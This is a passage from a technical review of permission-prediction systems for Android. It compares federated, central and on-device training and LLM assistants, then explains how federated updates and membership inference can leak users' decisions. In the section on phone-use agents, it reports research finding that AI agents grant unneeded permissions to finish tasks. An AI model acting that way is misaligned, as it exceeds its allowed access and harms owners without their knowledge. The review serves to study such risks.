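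The central study also suggests that leaving out the user's place did little harm. Participants allowed 85% of requests while travelling and 65% at home, but adding place barely improved a model that already had the app category and the permission. People use different apps in different places, so the app category already partly indicates where they are. However, the shortage of data from outside the home may have hidden part of the effect.

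Standard Android would have granted 15% of requests against the user's wishes, and Mendes and colleagues also tested how far prediction would reduce this share. The best model without expectation reduced it to 11%, and knowing expectation reduced it to 6.18%. Automation that used neither profiles nor expectation produced more of these violations than standard Android, despite an F1 of about 0.8. The researchers add that an automatic answer may not count as consent under European data protection law, so a predictor might have to recommend answers instead of giving them.

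### Learning on a single phone

In 2017 Olejnik, Dacosta and colleagues tested purely local learning in *SmarPer*, with 41 people who made 8,521 decisions over at least ten days each. Users could allow a request, deny it, or choose "obfuscate", which gave the app less precise data such as an approximate location. They chose obfuscation for 27% of requests. A separate model for each person, simple enough to train on a phone, predicted 80% of the decisions correctly. It made about half as many mistakes as fixed settings users had defined themselves, and it also beat a single model for everyone.

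The phones in that study only collected answers, and Olejnik and colleagues evaluated the predictions afterwards. Each person contributed about 200 decisions on average, which is a lot to ask of a new user.

In *Contextualizing Privacy Decisions for Better Prediction (and Protection)* (2018), Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues put a working predictor on phones. It based its predictions on the permission, whether the requesting app was visible, and how often the user had denied similar requests. When its confidence was low, it prompted the user to decide. When it denied a request, it often sent the app harmless fake data, such as a recording of whale song in place of microphone audio, so that the app would keep working.

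In a one-week trial with 37 people, the predictor matched users' preferences 95% of the time, compared with 80% for asking once and reusing the answer. Participants denied 24% of requests, so allowing every request would have been right about 76% of the time.

Wijesekera and colleagues first trained the system on the decisions of 131 people from an earlier study, and it then needed only 12 decisions from each new user. New users' answers stayed on their phones, but the earlier participants' answers went to the researchers. Those participants had said whether they would have allowed a request that an app had already made. Summarizing that study in *Contextual Permission Models for Better Privacy Protection*, Wijesekera, Reardon and colleagues report that an offline classifier predicted these answers correctly 96.8% of the time.

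| Training | Study | People | Result | Simple alternative on the same data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated | Brandão and colleagues | 93 | F1 0.90, accuracy 88% | Always allow: F1 0.80, accuracy 66% |
| Central | Mendes and colleagues | The same 93 | F1 0.88 | Always allow: F1 0.80 |
| Pooled start, then on the phone | Wijesekera and colleagues | 37, after 131 others | 95% correct | Ask once: 80% correct |
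| One user's data only | Olejnik and colleagues | 41 | 80% correct, with three possible answers | Fixed settings: about twice as many errors |

Only the first two rows use the same data. The others differ in the apps, the requests and the number of possible answers, so the 95% in one study and 88% in another are not evidence that learning on the phone is more accurate. The trial by Wijesekera and colleagues showed that a shared starting model can adapt to a new user after a few answers, which the federated study did not test. Federated learning could supply such a starting model without first collecting 131 people's decisions.

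### Assistants built on language models

Using a large language model is another way to avoid pooling users' decisions. The model already encodes general knowledge about which data people consider sensitive, so an assistant can apply this knowledge to one person's past decisions without training a new model.

Flemings, Fawaz and colleagues (2025) found that general knowledge alone predicted individuals' privacy decisions poorly. In *Personalizing Agent Privacy Decisions via Logical Entailment*, they present ARIEL, which checks whether an earlier decision logically determines the answer to a new request. For example, if a user has let an assistant give a bank their full social security number to open an account, that approval also covers a request from the same bank for part of the number for the same purpose.

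The language model first ranks the values in each field of a request, for example from the least to the most sensitive data and from the most to the least trusted recipient. It bases the rankings on the user's past decisions and fills gaps with general norms. When a new request arrives, ARIEL looks for past requests that differ from it in at most one field. An approval carries over if the new request ranks no higher in that field, and a refusal carries over if it ranks no lower. ARIEL follows the majority of the decisions that carry over, and asks the user if there is a tie or none do.

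The tests used survey answers about data sharing by smart-home assistants and in education, with 60 past decisions per person. On the smart-home questions, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached an F1 of 80.0% for approvals when it saw the past decisions in its prompt and could decline to answer. With ARIEL it reached 87.4%. Approvals made up 35% of the correct answers, so always approving would give an F1 of about 52%. The 87.4% is therefore a bigger improvement over the trivial answer than the federated predictor's 0.90.

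But ARIEL left 24% of the smart-home requests and 47% of the education requests to the user, and much of its advantage came from skipping hard requests. On the smart-home requests that ARIEL did decide, ordinary prompting with the same history scored 85.7% with GPT-5, less than two points below ARIEL. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was 0.2 points or less. ARIEL's reasoning helped more on the education data, where it led by 2 to 5.5 points.

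Even without pooled training, a company that runs the language model on its servers receives the user's past decisions in the prompt. Running the model on the phone would avoid this, and the results for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, are encouraging. ARIEL raised Gemma's F1 for approvals from 62.5% to 75.5% on the smart-home data and from 63.4% to 80.4% on the education data.

Flemings and colleagues did not test people with no past decisions. With 20 decisions per person instead of 60, F1 for approvals fell by only 3.4 points, but ARIEL could settle far fewer requests. Profiles still have an advantage for new users, because a handful of questions can be enough to assign someone a profile. The surveys also recorded one-time opinions, not binding decisions.

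*PrivacyAssist* (2026) describes an assistant that warns Android users when an app's permissions are inconsistent with its privacy disclosures. The assistant looks up current information about Android because the system changes every year and a language model's knowledge goes out of date. *PrivacySIM* (2026) is closer to permission prediction. It tests whether language models can simulate a person's privacy choices from a description of that person. In one set of questions, a fictional assistant planning a weekend trip asks whether it may share the dates with a weather app or an email with a local search service.

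Other researchers study agents that operate the phone themselves. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) sets up a test in which an agent must ask permission before reading sensitive data. The test records requests and actual use separately, and in one example two strong models behaved differently on the same task. *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (2026) examines how such agents respond to Android's own permission prompts and warns that trying to finish a task can lead them to grant permissions it does not need. Over long sessions across dozens of apps, these unnecessary grants can add up without the owner noticing.

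## What federated training hides and what its updates reveal

In the system of Brandão and colleagues, each phone sends the server weights that depend on its owner's decisions and so carry some information about those decisions. How much an observer can learn depends on which messages it receives and whether it can change them.

### What each observer sees

| Observer | Central training | Federated training | Federated training with secure aggregation |
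|---|---|---|---|
| The server | Every decision, with its context | Each phone's weights in every round, and every version of the shared model | Which phones took part, the sum of their weights in every round, and every version of the shared model |
| Another phone | Its own decisions and, if the predictor runs on the phone, the finished model | Its own decisions, and the shared model in every round it joins | The same as without secure aggregation |
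| Someone who only queries the finished model | The model's answers | The model's answers | The model's answers |

Brandão and colleagues describe plain federated training. They use secure aggregation for the k-means profiles but not for the neural network's weights.

Even so, the server never learns more from an update than it would from the raw decisions, because with those decisions it could run each phone's local training itself and get the same update. The server usually cannot work out from an update of about 12,000 numbers which requests someone refused and when.

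The main advantage of federated training is that nobody holds a store of raw decisions. An attacker who breaks into the server finds no table of who denied what, and a court can't order the operator to hand one over. The operator also can't mine the records years later for something else, such as when people sleep. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, published a paper on federated learning, *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), with Spain's data protection agency. The two agencies write that a breach is very unlikely to expose all the training data when no central store exists, and that controllers can better prevent unlawful reuse.

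This advantage depends on the server deleting each phone's weights after averaging them. Averaging does not require keeping the weights, but an operator that logged them would create a new store of personal information. It would be harder to interpret than the old one but subject to the same court orders.

Federated training also creates risks that central training does not have. *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares the two. Attackers on a centrally trained model are mostly its customers, who see its outputs after release. In federated training, they are mainly the server and the other clients, who can watch the model change throughout training and save its earlier versions. With all 93 phones taking part in every round, each of the 93 users could save every version. Comparing two successive versions shows how everyone's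 decisions together moved the average.

Bai and colleagues also count network eavesdroppers as possible attackers, though ordinary encrypted connections keep most of them out. Phones are harder to secure. The EDPS paper warns that an attacker can target the weakest device, and that phone owners lack the expertise and resources that organisations put into security.

The server could also send one person an altered model designed to make the returned update more revealing, since the phones train whatever network it sends them. In central training this would be pointless, because the server already has the decisions.

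### Reading the allow rate from one number

Even a server that follows the rules can learn something from a single update. The simplest example is the bias of the output neuron, a number that shifts all the model's predictions towards "allow" or "deny". Brandão and colleagues do not name their output function or measure of error, so this example assumes a sigmoid output with cross-entropy loss, the standard pair for yes-or-no answers.

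The network first computes a score z for a request, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability p that the user will allow it:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Let y be 1 if the user really allowed the request and 0 if not. The cross-entropy loss is

L = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

The slope of L with respect to p is (p − y) / (p(1 − p)), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives the slope of the loss with respect to the score, which is simply p − y. The bias b is added directly to the score, so its slope is the same. Averaged over all of a phone's requests, the gradient is

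gradient of b = average prediction − share of requests allowed

Suppose an untrained model predicts 0.5 for everything and the phone's owner allowed 30 of 100 requests. The gradient for the bias is then 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If the phone takes one step of size 0.1 from a bias of zero, it returns a bias of −0.02. The server has the starting value and the step size, so it can divide 0.02 by 0.1 to get the gradient, then subtract that from 0.5 to calculate that the owner allowed 30% of requests.

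A network predicts exactly 0.5 only if its output weights start at zero. With random starting weights, the predictions vary and the estimate is rougher. In later rounds, the server can run the current model on typical requests to estimate the average prediction and correct for it.

### Balancing hides one rate but not the others

The phones balance their training data, so the person in the example ends up with 70 approvals and 70 refusals, and the gradient of the bias is zero. It is also zero for everyone else who has given both kinds of answer, so this gradient no longer reveals their overall allow rate.

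Rates for individual permissions remain visible. Take a logistic regression, which has no hidden layer and gives each permission one weight. A permission's column is 1 for requests for that permission and 0 for all others, so only those requests contribute to the gradient of its weight:

gradient of the weight = share of records × (average prediction − share allowed)

Both the prediction and the share allowed now refer to that permission alone. The next table divides the same 100 decisions among three permissions. Balancing multiplies the number of approvals by 7/3 and leaves the number of refusals unchanged, which gives 140 records in total.

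| Permission | Allowed | Denied | Allowed after balancing | Gradient of its weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 3 | 32 | 7 | 0.089 |
| Contacts | 6 | 29 | 14 | 0.054 |
| Storage | 21 | 9 | 49 | −0.143 |

The signs alone show that this person tends to refuse location and contacts and to allow storage. To find the allow rate for a permission, the server has to separate it from that permission's share of the records, which it can do with a second round. Suppose the next version of the model predicts 0.4 instead of 0.5 for every location request, and the phone again takes one step on the same data. The gradient for location falls from 0.089 to 0.061. Lowering the prediction by 0.1 reduced the gradient by 0.028, so location must make up 28% of the records. Dividing 0.089 by 0.28 gives about 0.32, and subtracting that from 0.5 gives an allow rate of about 18%.

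The real rate is 3 out of 35, or 9%. Balancing inflated this rate and the other two, but it multiplied the odds of approval by the same factor for every permission, so the server still learns which permissions the person guards most closely and how much more closely than the others.

The system also gives away the overall rate by another route. After training, each phone tests the model on decisions that it has not balanced and sends the results to the server. If these include accuracy and F1, the server can calculate the share of test requests that the user allowed and the model predicted correctly:

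correctly predicted approvals = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1))

If a phone reports an accuracy of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.75, the operator can calculate that the model correctly predicted the user's approval for 15% of the test requests. Any other approvals are among the 10% of requests that the model got wrong, so the user allowed between 15% and 25% of the test requests. The phones could avoid revealing this by adding up their counts of right and wrong predictions through secure aggregation, since the operator only needs the totals.

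### Several local steps

So far we have assumed that each phone takes a single step using all its data. In federated averaging, phones usually take many steps, which makes it harder to infer their data from an update, because the predictions change after every step and the server receives only the final weights.

A model with only a bias shows the effect. For the person who allowed 30 of 100 requests, without balancing and with a step size of 1, the gradients in the first three steps are 0.200, 0.150 and 0.113, for a total change of 0.463. A server that divides this total by three and treats the result as a single gradient estimates an allow rate of 35% instead of 30%.

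More training steps do not keep increasing the protection, though. If the phone trains until the bias stops moving, the bias ends at −0.85, where the model predicts exactly 0.30, and the server can calculate the allow rate directly from it. If training is shorter, the server can simulate the phone with different allow rates and keep the one that reproduces the update. This search is easy with one weight and one unknown, but much harder with 12,000 weights and several hundred unknown requests.

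### Columns that never change

The actual network has a hidden layer of 100 neurons, so no single weight reveals a permission's allow rate as directly as in logistic regression. But one-hot encoding leaves a clearer trace in the updates, and that trace remains clear after several local steps.

An input column that contains only zeros has no effect on the network's score, so the gradients of its weights are zero. If no medical app on someone's phone has ever requested anything, all 100 weights leading out of the "medical" column return to the server unchanged. If any of those weights has changed, the phone has at least one such request in its training data. The same comparison shows the hours and weekdays on which the owner answered requests. Only training methods that shrink all the weights slightly at each step would disturb this pattern, and the server could correct for the shrinkage if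 it knew the amount.

The user's profile is another input, and it is the same in all of that person's records. With profiles from hierarchical clustering, the only profile weights that change are those for the user's own profile, so the server learns which profile it is. With k-means, the changes are proportional to the user's shares, as long as the phone uses plain gradient steps and feeds in the shares unscaled. A user with shares of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) changes the weights for the third profile six times as much as those for the first. If the server also knows that the third profile denies nearly everything, it can guess fairly well how this person answers.

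These leaks follow from the design, but nobody appears to have measured them on the COP-MODE data. They expose habits and the presence of certain kinds of app, but not individual answers. Recovering whole training records is harder, and the EDPS paper predicts that it would succeed for only a fraction of the data, depending on how the system works.

### Adding up the updates under masks

Secure aggregation keeps the server from seeing any individual phone's update. In the common version, each pair of phones agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One phone adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it, so the masks cancel when the server adds up the updates.

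In this example, each phone has a single number to report. The phones do arithmetic modulo 100, so 99 + 1 is 0. Ana and Bruno share the mask 71, Ana and Carla share 48, and Bruno and Carla share 90.

| Phone | Update | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 20 + 71 + 48 = 139 | 39 |
| Bruno | 35 | 35 − 71 + 90 = 54 | 54 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 − 48 − 90 = −133 | 67 |

The server adds 39, 54 and 67 to get 160, which is 60 on the circle, the same as 20 + 35 + 5. It learns nothing about Carla's update from her 67, because the random masks made every number from 0 to 99 equally likely.

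A real update needs a separate mask for every weight. Each pair of phones agrees on one short secret, and both feed it into the same generator to produce the same masks, so they don't have to send each other thousands of random numbers. With 93 phones and 12,000 weights, a phone would generate about 1.1 million masks per round, which is little work for a modern phone. To get an average weighted by the number of decisions, each phone multiplies its weights by its own number of decisions before masking them, and also submits that number under a mask. The server then divides the total of the multiplied weights by the total number of decisions.

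If Carla's phone loses its connection and her number never arrives, her masks remain in Ana's and Bruno's numbers and spoil the sum. Practical protocols therefore have each phone split its secrets into pieces and give them to the others in advance, so that enough of the remaining phones can rebuild its masks if it disappears. But a dishonest server could pretend that Carla had disappeared, have her masks rebuilt and then unmask the number she sent. To prevent this, each phone adds one more mask of its own, and the others help the server remove either that mask or the shared ones, but never both.

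### What the sum still gives away

The protection depends on how many phones take part honestly. As with the k-means centroids, if all but one member of a group work together, they can subtract their contributions from the total to get the last member's. This is easiest in small groups. Between them, Ana and Bruno also know both of Carla's shared masks. In the simple version above, they could give these masks to the server, which would calculate 67 + 48 + 90 = 205 and get her update of 5.

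A dishonest operator could group one real phone with 92 fake ones, because it usually decides who takes part in a round. This would be easier than corrupting 92 of 93 real people. Phones can refuse to join small groups, but refusing only helps if they can check that the other members exist.

Sums from different rounds can also expose one person. If the total is 60 with Carla and 55 without her, and the other updates have stayed the same, Carla's update is 5. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, uses the same subtraction in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). In its example, a company publishes the total pay of its engineers, €550,000, and an internal report gives €480,000 for a team that includes all but one of them. Anyone with both figures can work out that the remaining engineer earns €70,000.

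Model updates are harder to subtract than salaries because the shared model changes between rounds, and everyone's update changes with it. Subtracting one round's sum from another's therefore gives only an estimate of a person's update, unless a dishonest server sends out the same model twice. Brandão and colleagues include every phone in every round, which leaves fewer sums to compare than selecting phones at random each time, but the group will still change as people join and leave.

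Finally, secure aggregation does not alter the sum itself. If only one phone in the group has training records from medical apps, the whole change to the weights from the medical-app column comes from that phone. The server can see that change in full, but not which phone it came from. The sum also becomes the next shared model, which every phone receives. Secure aggregation therefore does not stop anyone from testing the model for traces of particular records, and reducing those traces requires adding noise.

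### When regulators treat updates and models as personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. If updates and models were anonymous, an operator could store and share them freely. In the EDPS paper, the two agencies warn against assuming that either is anonymous. They ask operators to assess, from the start of each project, whether anyone could extract information about an individual from the weights that the devices exchange. They are particularly concerned about local models, which may disclose more because each is trained on a single device's data. They list safeguards including secure aggregation, encrypted storage on the devices, protected hardware and differential privacy. The paper describes a technology and is not an official policy position of the EDPS.

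The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives similar advice in *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024). It tells organisations to consider attackers who observe gradients, follow the model over time, see a single client's update or manipulate the model. Organisations that find the exchanged information could expose people should combine federated learning with other protections. The ICO also cautions that adding noise does not automatically make the output anonymous, because the effect depends on how much is added.

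The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) deals with finished models. The Irish regulator had asked whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous, and the EDPB answered that this has to be decided case by case. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely, for every person in the training data, that someone could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. The assessment has to cover all the means that the operator or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

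Limiting what users can ask the model is not enough to support a claim of anonymity, because the EDPB also requires regulators to consider direct access to the model. In a federated permission predictor, every phone has direct access because it receives the weights. Operators can support the claim with attack tests, including tests for membership inference, but passing a test is evidence of resistance only to the attack tested.

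The EDPB also suggests documenting how much training data a model has for each parameter. By this measure, the case for anonymity is weaker for a phone's update than for the finished model. The 93 participants supplied about five decisions for each weight in a network of 12,000 weights, while one phone has about 700 decisions, or one for every 17 weights. The opinion sets no threshold, but an operator would find it hard to argue that an unmasked update is anonymous, because it comes from a known device and simple arithmetic can reveal the owner's habits.

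The case for treating masked updates as anonymous is stronger. Under the 2026 draft guidelines, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on what each could realistically do with them. An operator whose server can't remove the masks could argue that a single masked update is anonymous to it. But the EDPB also considers what several parties could do together, so the operator would have to show that it could not realistically get the missing masks from other phones or add fake participants. The EDPB cautions against relying on a lack of motive, and it accepts contractual promises only as a supplement to technical measures.

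The sum needs its own assessment. The draft treats a whole data set as personal if even one person in it remains identifiable and the operator does not handle the identifiable part separately. In one example, however, an analyst correctly infers one employee's salary but cannot tell whose it is, and the EDPB does not count this as identification. By that reasoning, the lone user of medical apps might remain anonymous in one round's sum, but not if comparing it with a round without that phone shows whose change it was. The draft may still change, as the EDPB was collecting comments on it until 30 October 2026.

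## How membership inference works

A membership inference attack tests whether a record the attacker already has, such as a refused location request, was in a model's training data. It is a hypothesis test that uses the model's behavior on that record as evidence.

*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes membership inference as a game. A referee trains a model on records drawn at random from a population, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of the training records or a new record from the same population. The attacker may query the model and draw more records from the population, and must then guess whether the record was in the training data. Most attacks calculate a score for the record and classify it as a member if the score exceeds a threshold.

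Any user of the permission system could run unlimited queries of this kind on their own phone. The tests described here require only those queries, though anyone who watches the training rounds can gather more evidence.

### From one threshold to a test for each record

The simplest attack uses only the model's loss on the record. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests membership. Carlini and colleagues credit this attack to *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017).

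Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier, with equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable. Some images are so easy that the model does well on them whether or not it was trained on them. The attack was much better at recognising non-members, and the 1% of images with the highest loss were all non-members.

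Shokri and colleagues had already introduced a more elaborate method in *Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2016). The attacker trains several imitations of the target model, called shadow models, on similar data, and so knows which records each one was trained on. The attacker queries each shadow model with its training records and an equal number of other records, labels the outputs "in" or "out", and trains a classifier to tell them apart. The attacker then uses the classifier on the target model's output for a record to predict whether the target was trained on that record.

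Both methods look for the same sign of membership in every record, but a loss that is suspiciously low for one record is normal for another. According to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024), early attacks applied one threshold to all records, and calibrating it to each record made them much stronger. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) does this calibration in four steps.

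1. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the candidate record and half without it.
2. For each shadow model, the attacker notes its confidence c in the record's real answer and converts this to log-odds, φ = ln(c / (1 − c)), which roughly follow a bell curve.
3. The attacker calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the "in" values and of the "out" values.
4. The attacker queries the target model and calculates how much more likely its φ is under the "in" curve than under the "out" curve.

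The logarithm of this likelihood ratio is

ln ratio = (φ − μ_out)² / (2σ_out²) − (φ − μ_in)² / (2σ_in²) + ln(σ_out / σ_in)

The Neyman-Pearson lemma from statistics shows that no test can find more members at a given false-alarm rate than one based on the true likelihood ratio. LiRA only approximates that ratio, because it reduces the whole model to one number and assumes its values follow bell curves.

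### Two permission requests under the test

Suppose an attacker has two candidate records for the permission predictor. In one, a user with a permissive profile refused a fitness app's request for their location on a Thursday between 18:00 and 19:00. In the other, a user with the same profile let a maps app see their location on a Saturday at noon. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Fitness app, refused | Maps app, allowed |
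|---|---|---|
| Target model's confidence in the real answer | 0.731 | 0.970 |
| Loss | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Log-odds φ | 1.00 | 3.48 |
| Mean φ of shadow models with the record | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Mean φ of shadow models without it | −0.4 | 3.4 |
| Standard deviation, both groups | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Likelihood ratio | about 47 | 1.02 |

For the fitness app, the first term of the formula is 1.4² / 0.5 = 3.92 and the second is 0.2² / 0.5 = 0.08. The standard deviations are equal, so the last term is zero. The difference is 3.84, so the target's answer is e^3.84, or about 47, times as likely if the training data included the refusal.

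The maps request gives a ratio of almost exactly 1, which is no evidence either way about membership. Nearly everyone lets maps apps see their location, so the model assigns that answer a high probability whether or not the record was in its training data. The loss test would have wrongly ranked the maps request as stronger evidence of membership than the other request, because its loss is a tenth as large.

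An attacker could answer "member" for the fitness record whenever φ is at least 1.0. On these invented curves, 34% of models trained with the record would reach that value, compared with 0.26% of models trained without it.

### The strongest current tests

LiRA needs many shadow models, and later methods try to use fewer. RMIA, from 2024, compares the candidate with many other records from the population and needs only a few extra models. Brännvall (2026), in *Exponential-Family Membership Inference*, shows that RMIA and LiRA are versions of the same likelihood-ratio formula. They differ in how many quantities they estimate separately for each record. LiRA estimates two means and two standard deviations. With eight shadow models, each standard deviation would be estimated from about four values.

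The best method depends on the attacker's computing budget. Brännvall compared the methods on 12 combinations of data and model, half of which used tabular data. At low false positive rates, the simpler versions generally did better with eight shadow models, and LiRA did better with 254. The order reversed at around 32 to 64 shadow models.

Brännvall's variant, BaVarIA, blends each record's spread with the typical spread across all records, and relies more on the record's own values as the number of shadow models grows. On average, it matched or beat LiRA with 16 or more shadow models. It also beat LiRA in 10 of the 12 cases where the attacker had only shadow models trained without the candidate. LiRA remains the usual reference point. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) says it is widely regarded as the closest practical approximation to a record's true vulnerability.

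The permission predictor is so small that an attacker could train hundreds of shadow models on an ordinary computer. Finding suitable data would be harder, because the attacker needs permission decisions from a similar group of people.

### Measuring an attack

The true positive rate is the share of members that an attack identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly calls members. For the fitness record, these rates are 34% and 0.26%. Yeom and colleagues define an attack's advantage as the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so random guessing has an advantage of zero.

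Raising the threshold lowers both rates. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. Mendes and colleagues used the same measure for permission predictors. Here it measures how well an attack separates members from non-members, and guessing again gives 50%.

Averages like these can hide serious leaks. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses for everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time for any user. Both are 50.05% accurate overall, but the first completely exposes a few people while the second is useless.

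They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%. On that measure, the loss test that was right 60% of the time found no members. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) report that on one image model, a single threshold for all records had a higher AUC than the version of LiRA that needs less computation (60% against 56%). But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, the single threshold found 0.1% of members, no better than guessing, while LiRA found 3.3%.

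### Rare members and false alarms

How far an attacker can trust a positive answer also depends on the base rate p, the share of candidates that really are members:

share of positive answers that are right = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

For example, an attacker might run an attack with a true positive rate (TPR) of 10% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% on 10,000 candidates.

| Members among the candidates | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Positive answers that are right |
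|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 500 | 50 | 91% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 10 | 99 | 9% |

The attack is the same in both rows. If one candidate in a hundred is a member, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.01%, a hundred times lower, for 91% of the candidates it flags to be members. The same applies to the fitness record's ratio of 47, which raises the probability of membership to 98% if half of such candidates are members, but only to 32% if one in a hundred is.

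Published tests mostly use equal numbers of members and non-members, which makes attacks look more accurate than they would be when most candidates are non-members. Suppose someone knows that a user refused a fitness app's location request once, but not at what hour of the week. There are 168 candidate records, one for each hour, and only one is real. With the rates in the table, a positive answer would be right about 6% of the time. Trying out values for an unknown field like this is a form of attribute inference.

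Attackers also cannot set their false positive rate exactly, because they have to choose the threshold using shadow models. Jebreel and Sánchez tested this on an image model they trained to avoid overfitting. With a target false positive rate of 0.001%, LiRA's actual rate averaged 0.033%. Its positive answers were right 91% of the time when one candidate in ten was a member, and 67% when one in a hundred was. The 67% figure had a standard deviation of 35 percentage points across target models.

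### Overfitting and unusual records

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data, because it has memorised details as well as learning general patterns. Yeom and colleagues proved that overfitting is enough to make membership inference possible, and that in some cases the attacker's advantage grows in proportion to the amount of overfitting.

They also proved that membership inference does not require overfitting. In their most extreme example, a malicious training program produced models that predicted almost as well as normal ones but whose answers revealed exactly which records they were trained on. Honest training can also leak membership without much overfitting.

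Membership inference depends on how the model treats individual records, which an average measure of overfitting can miss. The predictor learns from thousands of records that people let maps apps see their location, so removing one of them barely changes its predictions. Few records resemble a refusal that contradicts the rest of its profile, so the model's prediction for that refusal may depend on whether it was in the training data. Balancing the data probably increases this dependence, because it repeats a permissive user's few refusals.

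A model can also overfit in its confidence even when its accuracy shows little sign of it. One image classifier in Jebreel and Sánchez's tests was right on 99.9% of its training images and 93.6% of new ones, a fairly small gap. But its average loss was 71 times higher on the new images, and LiRA found 10.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Stronger measures against overfitting cut the loss ratio to 1.9 and the share of members LiRA found to 2.7%, while accuracy on new images rose slightly.

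Finally, enough accurate statistics can reveal membership by themselves. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, analyse a group of n people, each described by d numbers. The group's averages differ slightly from the population's, and each member pulls them slightly toward their own values. For each number, the attacker multiplies the group average's deviation from the population average by the candidate's deviation, then adds up the products. The sum can be decisive even though each product alone is very weak evidence of membership.

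In a permission profile with n = 31 members and d = 240 cells, if the server publishes exact averages, members score d/n = 7.7 on average, while outsiders score around 0 with a standard deviation of √(d/n) = 2.8. These figures assume that the cells are independent and that the attacker measures each in standard deviations. Real permission habits are strongly related across cells, so the attacker has less evidence than in this example. Gaucher and colleagues prove that, when d is larger than n, such an attack exposes at least one member of any group whose published averages have errors well below √d/n, however the publisher introduced those errors.

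### Results on tables of data

Most research on membership inference uses images, but permission decisions are rows in a table. In *SoK*, a systematic study of attacks on tabular data, Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) tested six attacks on nine data sets covering subjects such as income, liver disease and student dropout. For central training, they used six types of model, including a neural network with 128 hidden neurons, close to the 100 in the permission predictor.

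The attacks did poorly. Averaged over the models, the full version of LiRA had an AUC between 48% and 59%, depending on the data. At a false positive rate of 1%, it found between 1.2% and 4.8% of members. The best attack averaged 8.5%, but its results varied widely from model to model. Models built from decision trees leaked more than neural networks, logistic regression and naive Bayes, which resisted the attacks best.

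Overfitting was a poor predictor of membership inference risk. One tree-based model classified 98% of its training records correctly and only 53% of new ones, yet LiRA's AUC against it was 51%. Another model's accuracy was only about 13 points higher on training records than on new ones, but LiRA's AUC against it was nearly 60%.

Some of the test sets were too small to measure rare errors. The gallstone data had 318 rows, and about 40 non-members were left after Pêra and colleagues split it. With so few non-members, a false positive rate of 1% allows no false positives, and a single record can change the result.

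Earlier tabular tests had found much more leakage. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) lists the original LiRA results, in which the attack found 33% of members in a table of patients and 4% in a table of purchases, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Pêra and colleagues explain that the usual tabular benchmarks have many possible answers and need complex models. Permission prediction has two possible answers and a small network, so the results from Pêra and colleagues are probably the better guide. Regularisation also reduces leakage. When Jebreel and Sánchez applied it to the purchase data, LiRA's success fell from 4.5% to 0.8%, while accuracy fell by less than two points.

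Pêra and colleagues also looked at "single-outs", records with a unique combination of fields that an outsider might know, such as age and gender. Against one tree-based model, the attacks identified between 43% and 100% of them. Pêra and colleagues give no false positive rate for these figures, and an attack that labels every record a member would also score 100%. RMIA identified all 1,856 single-outs in one financial data set, but its average AUC on those data was only 52%, so it may have labelled very many records as members. Another data set had only eight single-outs.

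The question matters for permission data, where unusual combinations are common. Twenty app categories, 12 permissions and the 168 hours of the week already give 40,320 combinations. Most of the 65,261 answers in COP-MODE were about a few popular permissions, so many of the rarer requests were probably unique.

### What membership would reveal about a phone's owner

Membership can refer to a person or to a record. User membership means that someone's phone took part in the training. Knowing this reveals little about the person if most phones with the same permission manager take part. It would reveal more if the operator had recruited a particular group, such as the patients of one clinic.

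Record membership is more specific. A positive result for the fitness request means that someone with a permissive profile refused to share their location with a fitness app on a Thursday evening. But the attacker must already have the complete candidate record, including the user's decision. The app's developer may well have it, since the app can log when it asked and whether it received the data. The developer would then learn only that the phone took part. A jealous partner who had only guessed the record would learn more, because the result would confirm the guess.

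The predictor's inputs also contain no names. Pêra and colleagues point out that an ordinary membership attack on a federated model does not identify which participant a record came from. To identify the person, the attacker has to know from another source that only one person fits the record.

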